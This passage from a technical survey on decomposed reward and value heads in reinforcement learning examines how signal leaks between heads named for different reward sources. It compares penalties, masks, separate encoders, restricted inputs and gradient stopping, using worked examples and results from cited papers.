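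This condition detects the failure above. For the heads x1 and x2 − 0.6·x1, hold the treasure component x2 fixed. The treasure head then falls by 0.6 whenever the monster head rises by 1, so the heads are dependent and the penalty is positive. For the correct heads x1 and x2, holding either component fixed makes one head constant, so the heads are independent. The condition also detects the leakage that weight decay causes on correlated states, and a function of the agent's position that one head adds and the other subtracts.

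Like excess dependence, the condition doesn't detect swapped heads or a single head that outputs the whole reward, so training also needs a loss on each head's own label.

To apply the condition to a neural network, Funke and colleagues take the examples in a batch that share a value of one attribute. They shuffle the representations by pairing the part for that attribute from one example with the remaining parts from another. They train a second network, the discriminator, to classify combinations as real or shuffled, and train the main network to make the two indistinguishable. If the discriminator can't distinguish them, the parts are independent given that attribute's value.

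They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, a 3 or an 8 on each side, with parts of the images covered. The two digits mostly matched in the training pairs, and the researchers varied the test pairs from that correlation to its opposite. Accuracy stayed fairly constant with the conditional penalty but dropped with ordinary training and with the full independence penalty. The conditional penalty also did best on the celebrity photographs when the researchers removed many of the labels.

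Shuffling would raise three practical problems with reward heads. It works only for attributes with a few fixed values, so a collision reward of −2 or 0 qualifies, but a motor-torque penalty would need binning. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of attributes and values. The most serious problem is that strongly correlated attributes leave few examples in which they differ. If the monster and the treasure are each near half the time, and are both near or both far in 95% of states, a batch of 128 contains about three states in which the monster is near and the treasure is far.

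A conditional independence penalty also needs a label for every component it conditions on, so it can't be computed when training supplies only the total reward. No control study in this literature appears to have applied such a penalty to named reward heads.

### Penalising information about a known bias

A correlation penalty can miss even a complete dependence. If x is normally distributed with mean 0, a head that outputs x² has zero correlation with x although x determines it completely. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore penalise mutual information between a language-model reward model's preferences and an unwanted attribute b, such as which of two answers is longer. The objective is

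I(preference; the two answers) − λ·I(preference; b)

The usual ranking loss stands in for the first term, since minimising it raises a lower bound on that information. The second term is harder to compute, so the method replaces it with an upper bound. A small classifier q learns to predict b from H, the difference between the two answers' final trunk features. The bound compares how well q predicts each pair's own b with how well the same prediction fits the b of other pairs in the batch:

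average of log q(b_i | H_i) − average over i and j of log q(b_j | H_i)

A classifier that always outputs 50% gives zero. If the two values of b are equally common and the classifier is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence, the bound is 0.88 nats, although the true information is 0.37. The bound can therefore be loose, and it holds only if q fits the data well. A classifier too weak to find the attribute makes the penalty small while the information remains. Training alternates between improving q and updating the reward model. (The printed loss has a minus sign in front, which would increase the information when minimised. The stated aim requires the opposite sign.)

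The method's results differ widely by bias:

| Bias | Measurement | Ordinary reward model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Correlation of score with length | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| Bold text | Formatted answer wins | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| Lists | Formatted answer wins | 92.5% | 52.0% |
| Flattery | Accuracy when the worse answer flatters | 79.7% | 86.2% |

The formatting result is the strongest evidence that a penalty can remove unwanted signal. The researchers planted the bias by adding a small number of training pairs in which a formatted answer wrongly beat an unformatted one. Since formatting was unrelated to quality, formatted answers should win 50% of the time, and the penalised model came within two percentage points of that rate.

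Deleting the planted pairs worked equally well on this measure, with win rates of 49.0% and 52.5%. Deletion lowered all four accuracy scores that Li and colleagues report from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Their penalty raised three of the four and lowered the other from 98.3% to 93.0%.

For the flattery test, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some training answers and varied how often it appeared in the preferred answer (30%, 50% or 70% of the time). The figures in the table are for the hardest of nine settings, in which 80% of the training data was contaminated and the phrase appeared in the preferred answer 70% of the time. The penalised model beat the ordinary one in all nine settings, and in eight it beat InfoRM, which compresses the reward model's representation without targeting a specific bias.

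The small change for length is not necessarily a failure compared with the −0.03 in *ODIN*, because the two penalties act on different things. *ODIN* removes the correlation with length across all answers, which can leave a preference for length within each question. Li and colleagues penalise information about which of two answers to the same question is longer, but measure the correlation across all answers. If questions that need long answers also tend to get high scores, that correlation can stay high with no preference for length within a question. To judge either method, one would need to measure both the correlation across all answers and the preference within each question on the same model.

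Some of the correlation may also be correct. Preferred answers in the training data averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, so the model didn't simply learn from the preference labels that longer is better. If longer answers on the test set really are better, pushing the correlation to zero would be the same mistake as forcing zero correlation between the monster and treasure heads.

Li and colleagues also describe a causal penalty from 2025, which pushes the scores of different groups of answers towards the same distribution. It measures the difference between groups with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that, with the usual comparison functions, is zero only when two distributions are identical. They argue that this is too strict and can push together the scores of answers that really differ, but they didn't test this claim because the method's code was not public. Their objection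 also applies to reward heads. If states near the monster really do contain a different amount of treasure from states far from it, a treasure head with the same distribution of outputs in both is wrong.

Applying the information penalty unchanged to a decomposed reward network would also cause a problem, because the penalty acts on trunk features. Removing all information about length from the trunk is harmless when there is only one head, but if a monster head and a treasure head share a trunk, removing the treasure's position would also take away information the treasure head needs. The penalty would have to act on each head's output, or on layers that belong to only one head.

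### Limiting what a head can encode

A related approach limits each representation to information about its own label, without naming a bias to remove. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that an ordinary concept model trains each representation z_j to predict its concept c_j but does nothing to keep z_j from encoding other information. In principle, z_j could contain the whole image and still achieve a low loss.

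Their penalty is the conditional mutual information I(z_j; x | c_j), where x is the input. It is zero when the input adds no information about z_j beyond the concept label c_j. A small function predicts z_j from the label, and the penalty measures how far the actual z_j is from that prediction. With normally distributed noise, the penalty reduces to the squared error between the network's output and a target that depends only on the label. The target is +3 or −3 for a yes-or-no concept and three times the label for a continuous one. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty.

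The researchers hid some factors that the task needed, then measured how much information the representations contained about them beyond what the concept labels provided. The leakage column gives this as a percentage of the uncertainty in the hidden factors, before and after the strongest penalty.

| Images | Leakage | Accuracy on the final task |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1 → 0.0 | 99.9% → 24.9% |
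| Simple shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1 → 0.0 | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 → 17.6 | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8 → 2.4 | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4 → 0.7 | 91.1% → 88.7% |

On the two simpler sets, the penalty removed all the measured leakage and task accuracy collapsed. The concepts alone could not solve those tasks, so the earlier accuracy depended on the leaked signal. Concept accuracy barely changed on any set, falling by at most half a point. On the everyday photographs, the penalty removed almost none of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that complete removal is harder on varied images and depends on how expressive the network is.

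A low leakage score doesn't mean that the leaked signal has a small effect. On the simple shapes, the weakest setting of the penalty cut leakage from 18.1 to 2.5, but task accuracy was still 100%. Accuracy was about 30% once the leakage was gone, so a small amount of leaked information was enough to solve the whole task.

The penalties removed information more easily when the task didn't need it. Ordinary concept models leaked some information about an irrelevant position or orientation (7.4 on the object images and 20.6 on the shapes), and even the weakest penalty reduced both values to zero.

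For reward heads with their own labels, the penalty adds less than it seems to. A head that outputs a single number and learns by squared error is already trained towards a target that depends only on its own label. The information limit has nearly the same form, so applying it to the output mostly increases the weight on the component's own loss, which helped concept models only up to a point. It could do more on a head's private layers, which have many features and no label of their own. The hidden-factor results also apply to a reward source that no head is named for. If the limit succeeds, the named heads stop predicting that reward and the predicted total becomes wrong.

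### Masks that keep the heads' inputs apart

All the penalties discussed so far rely on labels for the components or for the bias. *RD2*, by Lin and colleagues, uses only the total reward and limits which parts of the state each head can use.

The method multiplies the trunk's features by a mask for each head, with values between 0 and 1, so that head i reads the features f(s) scaled by m_i(s). Three terms make up the loss. The sum term is the squared error between the observed reward and the sum of the heads. The mask term makes each head's input small, and the diversity term makes the inputs different:

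mask loss = Σ_i log(Σ_l m_i,l)

diversity loss = −Σ_i≠j log(Σ_l max(0, m_i,l − m_j,l))

Here l runs over the features. A feature adds to the diversity term for the pair (i, j) when head i uses it more than head j does. If head j uses every feature at least as strongly as head i does, the inner sum is zero and the loss is infinite. This rules out most of the bad splits in Monster–Treasure. If each head predicts half the reward, both use all the features. If one head predicts all the reward, the other uses no features. If the monster head also predicts half the treasure reward, it uses every feature that the treasure head uses.

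A second version of the diversity term trains an extra network to predict head i's output from head j's masked features, and penalises the heads when the prediction is accurate. Lin and colleagues used the simpler version above in Monster–Treasure. They found the diversity requirement was critical in their experiments.

In that test the masks settled on the correct inputs: the agent and the monster for one head, the agent and the treasure for the other. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method separates the two rewards completely. Their example predictions are close to the true components, with a remainder:

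| Event | Treasure head (true) | Monster head (true) | Sum of heads (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure found | 1.85 (2) | 0.13 (0) | 1.99 (2) |
| Monster touched | −0.14 (0) | −1.86 (−2) | −2.00 (−2) |
| Neither | 0.11 (0) | −0.15 (0) | −0.04 (0) |
| Both at once | 1.92 (2) | −1.84 (−2) | 0.08 (0) |

The monster head outputs 0.13 when the treasure reward is 2, or 6.5% of that reward. It is hard to say whether this is treasure signal. The two heads' errors have opposite signs in all four rows. They mostly cancel in the first three, and in the last the treasure head's error cancels half of the monster head's. This is roughly what one would expect if a function of the agent's position had moved from one head to the other.

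The loss can't prevent such a shift, because the shift changes neither the correct masks nor the sum. A table of four examples isn't enough to distinguish the shift from a response to the treasure. Moving the treasure while keeping the agent and the monster still would distinguish them.

Multiplying a feature by a mask also doesn't remove information unless the mask is exactly zero. If the mask scales a feature by 0.01, the next layer can scale it back up by 100. The scaled feature counts as less information in the mask loss, because the entropy of a continuous variable falls with its scale, but the head can still read the feature.

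On Atari games, where the state is an image, the masks change from frame to frame. Lin and colleagues show the heads' outputs in a few frames. In each event below, the game gives only one kind of reward, so the other head should output 0. The last column is the other head's share of the predicted total.

| Game | Reward paid | Head for this event | Other head | Share in other head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
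| UpNDown, jumping on a car | 2 | 1.68 | 0.34 | 17% |
| UpNDown, jumping on a car | 2 | 1.98 | 0.03 | 1% |
| UpNDown, hitting a flag | 3 | 2.85 | 0.13 | 4% |
| UpNDown, hitting a flag | 3 | 2.78 | 0.35 | 11% |
| Gopher, filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 14% |
| Gopher, filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 21% |
| Gopher, catching a gopher | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 26% |
| Gopher, catching a gopher | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 29% |

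In Gopher, the ground head outputs 0.21 when the player catches a gopher, but only 0.12 when the player fills a hole. Anyone who reads that head as "reward from the ground" would conclude that catching a gopher improves the ground more than filling a hole does. These frames were chosen for illustration, so average leakage could be higher or lower. They show that heads trained with a penalty can look right on a saliency map, with one on the ground and one on the gopher, while more than a quarter of a reward is assigned to the wrong head.

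### Heads whose policies disagree

One can also compare heads by the behaviour they would produce. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for components that an agent can collect separately, again with only the total as a signal. For each component i they train π_i, the policy that collects as much of component i as possible. Write U_i(π_j) for the discounted amount of component i that an agent collects while following π_j. The method maximises

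Σ_i U_i(π_i) − Σ_i≠j U_i(π_j)

The first sum is large when each policy collects a lot of its own component, and the second is large when a policy pursuing one component also collects another.

Take two treasures in different corners, and suppose that a policy aimed at one collects 10 of its own reward and 1 of the other's by accident. If each head holds one treasure, the score is 20 − 2 = 18. If one head holds both, its policy might collect 12, while the other head's reward is zero everywhere, so its policy wanders and collects perhaps 2 of the first head's reward. The score is then 12 − 2 = 10. If each head holds half of everything, the two sums cancel exactly and the score is 0. (The numbers are made up.)

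The network outputs positive shares that add up to 1 and multiplies them by the observed reward, so the components always add up to that reward. For fixed policies the objective is linear in these shares, which favours giving each reward entirely to one head. Grimm and Singh measured how concentrated the shares were on three Atari games, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means the reward goes to a single head. The average scores ranged from 0.940 to 0.995.

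To compute the second sum, the method needs the reward each policy would earn from the same starting state, so it resets the environment to that state and runs every policy for 10 steps. A game emulator allows such resets but a physical robot doesn't, and Lin and colleagues cite this limitation as a reason for avoiding comparisons between policies. An earlier method from the same group, *Distributional Reward Decomposition*, also encourages policies to differ, using a divergence term covered in the discussion of separate encoders.

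Training could also collapse into the trivial splits that the objective is meant to exclude. Grimm and Singh show three runs, picked to illustrate different outcomes, that trained four heads on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. One run put all four rewards into a single head, another put three in one head and the last in a second, and the third gave each corner its own head. If a component shrinks towards zero early in training, its policy has nothing to learn from and never collects any reward, so the component can't recover.

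Their remedy gives the most weight in the first sum to the component that currently earns the least. This reduced the problem considerably but didn't eliminate it, so they also trained four decompositions for each experiment and published the one with the highest score. The score separated good runs from collapsed ones, so it is a useful check that needs no component labels.

Components that an agent can collect separately may not be the ones an engineer would name. With two heads on the grid, each head took half of the map. In the Atari games, the heads mostly divided the reward by the position of the player or the player's laser. Two kinds of reward that always come together, such as a coin and the gem beside it, would end up in the same head, because splitting them would make each head's policy collect the other head's component too.

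The shares also can't represent the rewards in Monster–Treasure. When the agent finds the treasure and touches the monster in the same step, the total reward is 0. Any share of 0 is 0, so the heads can't output +2 and −2. Grimm and Singh clipped the Atari rewards to between 0 and 1, so their game experiments contain no penalties like the monster's.

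## How much do separate encoders help?

Giving each head its own trunk completely removes the leakage caused by shared parameters. The cross-update from one head to another passes through the parameters they share, and separate networks share none. A monster label therefore can't change the treasure network's output in any state, however large the error or the step size. Separate encoders don't remove the leakage that comes from correlated training states. In the guarded-treasure example, the monster head was already a separate network with its own labels, and it still put a weight of 0.225 on the treasure.

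### What still connects separate networks

Separate encoders help little when training supplies only the total reward. The networks then receive the same error, just as heads on a shared trunk do, so how they split the total depends on their random starting weights, not their names. They also affect each other through this error, because once one network predicts part of the total, the other no longer learns that part.

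Gradient clipping can add a weaker link between the networks. Many training programs shrink all gradients together when their combined size exceeds a limit. If that limit covers both networks, a large error in the monster network makes the treasure network take a smaller step. This mainly changes the speed of learning, and a separate limit for each network avoids it, as in *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026).

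Separate value networks can still interact through the policy, because an error in one can change the agent's behavior and therefore the training targets of the others. This isn't leakage in itself, because the true component values also change with the policy.

### Degrees of separation

In the most separate design, each head has its own network. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) trains a legged robot with an arm, using one value network, or critic, for each of three reward groups: locomotion, manipulation and the schedule of foot contacts.

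A design that shares the lower layers and separates the upper ones uses fewer parameters than fully separate encoders. The cross-update then includes only the shared parameters, and a lower split leaves fewer of them. But if the last shared layer is too narrow to keep the monster and the treasure distinct, the private layers above it cannot recover the difference.

Other designs share every layer up to the final feature vector and rescale its features for each head. RD2 rescales them with masks that change from state to state, while a learned embedding uses multipliers that depend only on the head.

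The term "multi-critic" can mean separate encoders or separate heads on a shared encoder. *SkillX* (2026), on humanoid soccer, trains "skill-specific critics", but these are separate heads on a common feature extractor, which saves parameters. *APEX* (2025), on legged robots, also uses "multiple critics" to mean two heads, one for imitating a style of movement and one for the task.

### Separating heads without component labels

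In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin and colleagues tried two of the partly separate designs on Atari games, using only the total score. Their agent predicts a probability distribution over future reward instead of only its average. Each head outputs the distribution for one component, and the network combines these into a distribution for the total, treating the components as independent.

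Assuming independence distorts the heads when the components are related. Suppose the two future rewards from a given state each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Their total has variance 3.2, but combining two correct heads as if they were independent would give only 2. To fit the total, the heads have to learn distributions that are too wide. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the components usually aren't independent, but a version without the assumption performed worse.

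To push the heads apart, the method finds the action that each head scores highest in a state. Training then favours a large difference between the distributions of total reward that the network predicts for those two actions. If each head predicts half the reward, both score the same action highest and there is no difference. Unlike Grimm and Singh's method, this doesn't require resetting the game, because it compares predictions instead of running each policy. It can still allow some bad splits. If one head predicts all the reward and the other is nearly constant but scores a bad action slightly higher, the predicted totals for the two actions can still be very different.

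Heads that read the same features can be exchangeable, so Lin and colleagues first split the features into pieces, one for each head. They found that this was "not enough" for good separation, but they give no measurements. The split was probably not enough because the layers below it were still shared and could put the same information into every piece.

They then gave each head a code, a list of zeros with a single 1 in that head's position. A small learned layer turns the code into one multiplier per feature, and the head reads the multiplied features. This gives the heads different inputs and can influence which head learns which reward. As with RD2's masks, however, a head can still use any feature whose multiplier isn't exactly zero.

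The main evidence of separation comes from Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots sharks, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Lin and colleagues calculated each head's implied reward along one stretch of play, as its current value minus the discounted value at the next step. The first head supplied most of the reward when the submarine rescued divers and refilled its oxygen, and the second when it shot sharks. When they counted each head's preferred actions, also over a single stretch of play, the first tended to favour going up and the second going down while firing. Saliency maps highlighted the oxygen for one head and the sharks for the other. When each head controlled the submarine alone, the first stayed near the surface, while the second attacked sharks and soon ran out of oxygen.

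These results show that the heads learned different things, which roughly match two sources of reward. They don't show how much shark reward remained in the diver head, because the paper doesn't compare either head with its true reward component. The ablation removes parts of the method in turn and reports game scores, so it can't show whether the embedding improved the separation.

The fact that the submarine ran out of oxygen may even show a fault in the shark head. A submarine without oxygen can't shoot any more sharks, so the true future shark reward depends on the oxygen level, and a correct shark head would prefer to surface when the oxygen is about to run out. The value that surfacing has for future shark reward may have gone to the other head. The failure could also be ordinary error, because the heads never controlled the submarine alone during training, and doing so may have led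 to unfamiliar states.

### Giving each head only the variables it needs

A stronger measure is to remove the other concern's variables from a head's input. A head that doesn't receive the treasure's position can't respond when only the treasure moves.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent collects fruit. Five of ten possible locations hold a fruit in each episode, and each fruit is worth 1. The network has 110 yes-or-no inputs, 100 for the agent's position and ten for the presence of each fruit. These feed a shared layer of 250 units and then ten value heads, one per location. In the restricted version, each head receives only the agent's position and the input for its own fruit.

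The heads trained on their own reward signals learned better than an ordinary network of the same shape trained on the total reward, and restricting the heads' inputs improved them further. The same restriction made the network trained on the total reward worse, probably because the best total value depends on combinations of fruit, which a sum of single-fruit functions can't represent.

Suppose, for example, the agent is two steps from one fruit and three steps from another in the opposite direction, and γ is 0.9. If the farther fruit is alone, its value is 0.9², or 0.81. If the nearer one is also there, the best route collects it first and reaches the farther one on the seventh step, so the farther fruit's value falls to 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The farther fruit's head can't output the correct value in both cases if it doesn't receive the nearer fruit's input.

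van Seijen and colleagues got their best results with heads that assume the agent moves at random. A random walk reaches a given fruit equally fast whatever else is on the grid, so each head really does need only its own fruit's input. The sum of these heads isn't the value of the best policy, but choosing the action with the highest sum worked well on navigation tasks. For value heads, then, whether an input is irrelevant depends on the policy that the head assumes. Heads that predict immediate reward avoid this problem.

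In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the same approach scored 25,304 points from the standard start and 23,770 from varied starting points. A human player scored 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier learning methods scored 6,673 and 2,251. The agent learned nearly 1,800 separate value functions, each for reaching one location on one of the game's maps, and stored them in tables. It valued each ghost, pellet or fruit by taking the function for that object's current location and multiplying it by a fixed weight.

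This design prevents the ghost head from picking up pellet reward, but the head can still be inaccurate because it values the ghost as if the ghost stood still and Ms. Pac-Man moved at random. The score doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because the agent also had object positions extracted from the screen, hand-set weights and extra heads for exploration.

The guarded-treasure example shows how much restricting inputs can help beyond using separate networks. The table gives the monster head's behaviour after training at a correlation of 0.9. The first row is for the trunk that passes on a single number, trained without a weight penalty, and the other two rows use the earlier penalty of 0.1.

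| Monster head | Change in output when the treasure signal rises by 1 | Error where the signals are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk that passes on one number | 0.5 | 50% |
| Separate network, both signals as input | 0.225 | 12.6% |
| Separate network, monster signal only | 0 | 0.8% |

In this example, restricting the inputs makes component labels unnecessary. If one head receives only the monster signal and the other only the treasure signal, training on the total alone gives each head a weight of 0.95 on its own signal. Their outputs then have the true correlation of 0.9, so there is no excess dependence.

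### When the permitted variables carry the other concern

The last row of the table holds only if the monster signal contains nothing else about the treasure. In Monster–Treasure, both heads need the agent's position. If the treasure always stays in the same corner, that position is enough to tell whether the agent has found it, so withholding the treasure's coordinates makes no difference. If the only label is the total reward, the monster head can learn any share of the treasure reward. Separate labels limit this, but where the two concerns occur together, the monster head can still use the corner as a sign of the monster. The remedy is again to change the training states, here by moving the treasure.

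The fruit task largely avoids this problem because the fruits appear at random. With five fruits in ten locations, the presence of fruit at any two locations has a correlation of only −0.11.

Inputs that belong to a single concern are harder to find in robotics. Yardımcı (2026), in *Critic Architecture Matters*, trains a humanoid with one critic for walking and another for reaching. The reaching critic receives the arm's joint positions and the target, but also the body's motion and information about the legs. The body and leg inputs could let it respond to the quality of the walk, but it may also need them, because a robot that is about to fall will reach few targets.

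Restricting inputs also requires the designer to know which variables matter to each concern and to have them as separate inputs. Lin and colleagues rejected the approach for general use because it relies on this prior knowledge. When the input is an image, the designer first has to extract the objects, as van Seijen and colleagues did for Ms. Pac-Man.

### Comparisons with shared networks

Most robotics papers compare several critics with one critic for the summed reward, so their results, like those of *Multi-Critic Actor Learning*, don't distinguish the effect of separate trunks from that of separate outputs. *Embrace Collisions* (2025), on humanoid robots that fall and get up, found that a policy trained with a single critic reached similar performance but learned much more slowly and produced movements with spikes in joint acceleration.

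Yardımcı's humanoid results show how much such comparisons can depend on the test. The original test held the robot's fingers open, although the policy trained with a combined critic had moved them during training. A second test let that policy move its fingers. The table gives the results for reaching while standing.

| | Separate critics | Combined critic, fingers held open | Combined critic, fingers moving |
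|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to reach a target | 6.5 | 22.6 | 8.3 |
| Valid reaches per 1,000 steps | 14.3 | 7.0 | 12.7 |
| Share of attempts that were valid reaches | 65.2% | 53.8% | 59.4% |

The speed advantage of separate critics fell from 3.5 times to 1.3 times when the fingers were allowed to move. Even this smaller gap may not come from the critics, because the comparison has one training run per design and the runs also differed in curriculum, reward weights and update rule. Yardımcı reports the gap without attributing it to the critics.

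Che and colleagues made a more direct comparison on 57 Atari games, between four separate value networks and four heads on a shared trunk. Even after they widened the shared trunk to match the separate networks' 321.4 million parameters, it scored slightly lower, so size alone doesn't explain the separate networks' advantage. The shared trunk averaged 1.029 and the separate networks 1.065, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

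Separation alone doesn't explain the result either, because the networks passed features to one another through connections that blocked gradients. Removing these connections lowered the score by 0.10. The four networks also predicted the same reward with different discount factors, so they correspond to time horizons rather than to concerns such as monsters and treasure.

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* compared critic designs for a simulated walker trained on 100 terrains. A single shared critic reached a return of 90.7 on new terrains, while two partly shared designs, which gave each terrain some parameters of its own, reached 155.6 and 190.4. Giving every terrain its own network made learning much slower than with either partly shared design.

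That result probably overstates the problem for reward heads. Each terrain's network could learn only from its own terrain, whereas every reward head can learn from every state if every state has a label for each component. A separate treasure network would then train on as many states as a shared one. But it would have to learn to represent the agent's position from treasure labels alone, which provide little information if the agent seldom finds treasure.

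These studies measured the agent's performance, how fast it learned, or how smoothly it moved. None reports leakage between heads named for different concerns, with or without separate encoders.

### The cost in parameters and data

In the fruit network, the shared layer and ten heads have 37,790 parameters, counting a constant term for each unit. Ten complete networks of the same width would have 287,540, or 7.6 times as many. But ten narrower networks with restricted inputs, each with 35 units, would have 37,140, slightly fewer than the shared version. Networks this small may be enough if each concern is simple.

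*DiGrad* (2018), which trains one policy for several tasks, prefers a single critic with one output per task, partly because it needs far fewer parameters. It also argues that the shared layers capture the correlation between the tasks' actions. That can speed up learning, but the same layers can also carry one head's signal to another.

The four networks of Che and colleagues have about four times as many parameters as the unwidened shared trunk, but took only about 12% longer to train than a single network because most of the time went into simulating the games. In tests on simulated robots, the same design fell behind a single critic during the first half of training and overtook it in the second. The researchers suggest that the extra networks may need time to learn useful features, so a project limited to a short run might not see a benefit.

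Separate encoders are harder to use in reward models for language, because the trunk is a whole language model and each head may be only a list of weights. Separate encoders for five attributes would mean training and running five language models. Separating only the upper layers takes less compute, but the shared layers below can still carry cross-updates unless they are frozen.

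## What does stopping gradients prevent, and what does it leave?

Gradient stopping blocks a loss from updating the layers below a chosen point. Like separate encoders, it can keep one head's labels from changing another head's output, but it needs no extra parameters. It limits only what the lower layers learn from, so they still pass their features upwards, even if those features mix several concerns.

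### The operation

The notation sg(z) means a quantity z with a stop-gradient applied. It equals z in the forward pass, but backpropagation treats it as a constant, so no gradient passes through it to the parameters that compute z.

Suppose a trunk with one parameter θ computes the feature φ = θx, and the monster head outputs wφ. With θ = 2, x = 1, w = 0.5 and a label of 0, the output and the error are both 1. The gradient is 2 for w and 0.5 for θ, so a step of size 0.1 moves w to 0.3 and θ to 1.95. If the head reads sg(φ) instead, w still moves to 0.3 but θ stays at 2, so a treasure head on the same trunk keeps its output. In the cross-update formula, the stop replaces J(s)ᵀw_i with zero.

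An engineer can put the stop in several places:

| Position of the stop | Losses that train the trunk | Losses that train the heads |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | Every head's own loss, and the loss on the total | Own loss, and the loss on the total |
| Below all heads | None | Own loss, and the loss on the total |
| Below all heads but the monster head | Whatever reaches it through the monster head | Own loss, and the loss on the total |
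| Between the heads and the part that combines them | Every head's own loss | Own loss only |

### Below all heads

If no other loss reaches the trunk, stopping gradients between the trunk and every head freezes the trunk as earlier training left it. If each head also has its own labels and no loss acts on the total, it learns exactly the weights it would have learned alone, so monster labels can't affect the treasure head.

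The heads can still leak, because they can only use the features the trunk supplies. Suppose the monster component x1 and the treasure component x2 are independent, each with variance 1, and the frozen trunk outputs a single feature:

f = 0.8·x1 + 0.6·x2

The best monster head multiplies f by 0.8, and the best treasure head multiplies it by 0.6.

| Monster component | Treasure component | Feature | Monster head | Treasure head |
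|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heads' outputs have a correlation of 1, although the true components are uncorrelated. The treasure head responds more strongly to the monster (0.48) than to the treasure (0.36). More data or a different loss can't fix this, because every possible head outputs a multiple of f and so mixes monster and treasure in the ratio 4 to 3.

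A second feature can solve the problem even if it also mixes x1 and x2. If the trunk also outputs g = 0.6·x1 − 0.8·x2, the monster head can output 0.8f + 0.6g, which is exactly x1. But the second feature has to be large enough for the heads to use. If the trunk outputs g at a tenth of that size, and the heads use the weight penalty of 0.1 from the guarded-treasure example, the monster head outputs about 0.61·x1 + 0.39·x2. If the trunk were trainable rather than frozen, it could enlarge g.

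### Below all heads but one

This placement protects one head but makes the others less accurate. Suppose the trunk passes on one number and the two concerns, monster and treasure, correlate at 0.9. Without a stop, the trunk carries the average of the two components, and each head explains 95% of the variance in its own component. If only the monster loss reaches the trunk, the trunk carries only the monster component, and the monster head predicts it perfectly. The treasure head then outputs 0.9 times the monster component, which explains 81% of the treasure component's variance but contains no separate treasure signal.

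A head can also use features learned by a separate network, even if its loss can't change that network's layers. In Che and colleagues' work, for example, four value networks receive one another's features through connections that block gradients.

### Between the heads and the total

Stopping gradients just before a plain sum leaves the loss on the total with nothing to train, because the sum has no parameters. This placement therefore works only if the heads have their own labels. It is useful when the total includes reward that no head is named for.

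Call that extra reward u, and suppose there are K heads that can represent any function of the state. Training minimises the squared error on the total plus λ times each head's squared error on its own label. Each head then exceeds its own component by

u / (K + λ)

With two heads, each head absorbs a third of the unnamed reward u when λ = 1 and a twelfth when λ = 10. Stopping gradients before the sum prevents the heads from absorbing any of u, but the predicted total is then wrong by u.

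An extra unnamed head could take this reward instead. The total would be sg(monster head) + sg(treasure head) + extra head, and the loss on the total would train only the extra head, provided that head had its own layers or the trunk was frozen. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* tested an extra output without a stop. The task depended on three independent concepts, but the model had labels for only two. Without the extra output, each named output also predicted the missing concept, with a score of about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The extra output didn't reliably fix this. Its own score for the missing concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, and it sometimes carried information about the named concepts. A stop would at least have kept the missing concept's signal from being trained into the named outputs, but the paper doesn't test one.

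### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck model

The best measurements of what stopping gradients before the final stage achieves come from concept bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training them. In joint training, the loss on the final answer updates both the concept detector and the final stage. In sequential training, the detector learns only from concept labels, and the final stage then learns from the detector's predictions, which has the same effect as stopping gradients between the two. Independent training uses the same detector, but the final stage learns from the true concepts.

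Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the schemes by allowing each model only one concept. The task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, normally from ten clinical concepts. A single concept should predict the grade poorly, so a model that still does well must be getting other information through that concept. The table gives the typical error in the predicted grade, averaged over five runs. The last row shows a model given the true concept values.

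| Training | Range over the ten single concepts | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one concept worked almost as well as ten, so the detector must have encoded information about the grade in it. Sequential and independent training gave errors close to those of the true concepts. Sequential training had a slightly lower error than the true concept in nine of the ten cases, which could mean a little leakage but doesn't establish it. With all ten concepts, blocking the final loss didn't increase the error, which was 0.42 in both cases.

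Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to see which parts of a bird photograph influenced the "wing pattern" concept. In both the jointly and the independently trained models, the whole bird influenced it. They suspect that saliency maps may be poorly suited to these models. Correlated training data could also explain the result, because in this dataset every bird of a species has the same concept labels. Any feature that identifies the species therefore also predicts its wing pattern, and stopping gradients doesn't remove that correlation.

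### Leakage without the final loss

A concept score can leak even if no gradient from the final loss reaches it. The clearest case is another experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls*, on handwritten digits. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". They trained the concept detector first, fixed it, and then trained a second network to do the task from the detector's two probabilities. The second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% that the true concept values would give.

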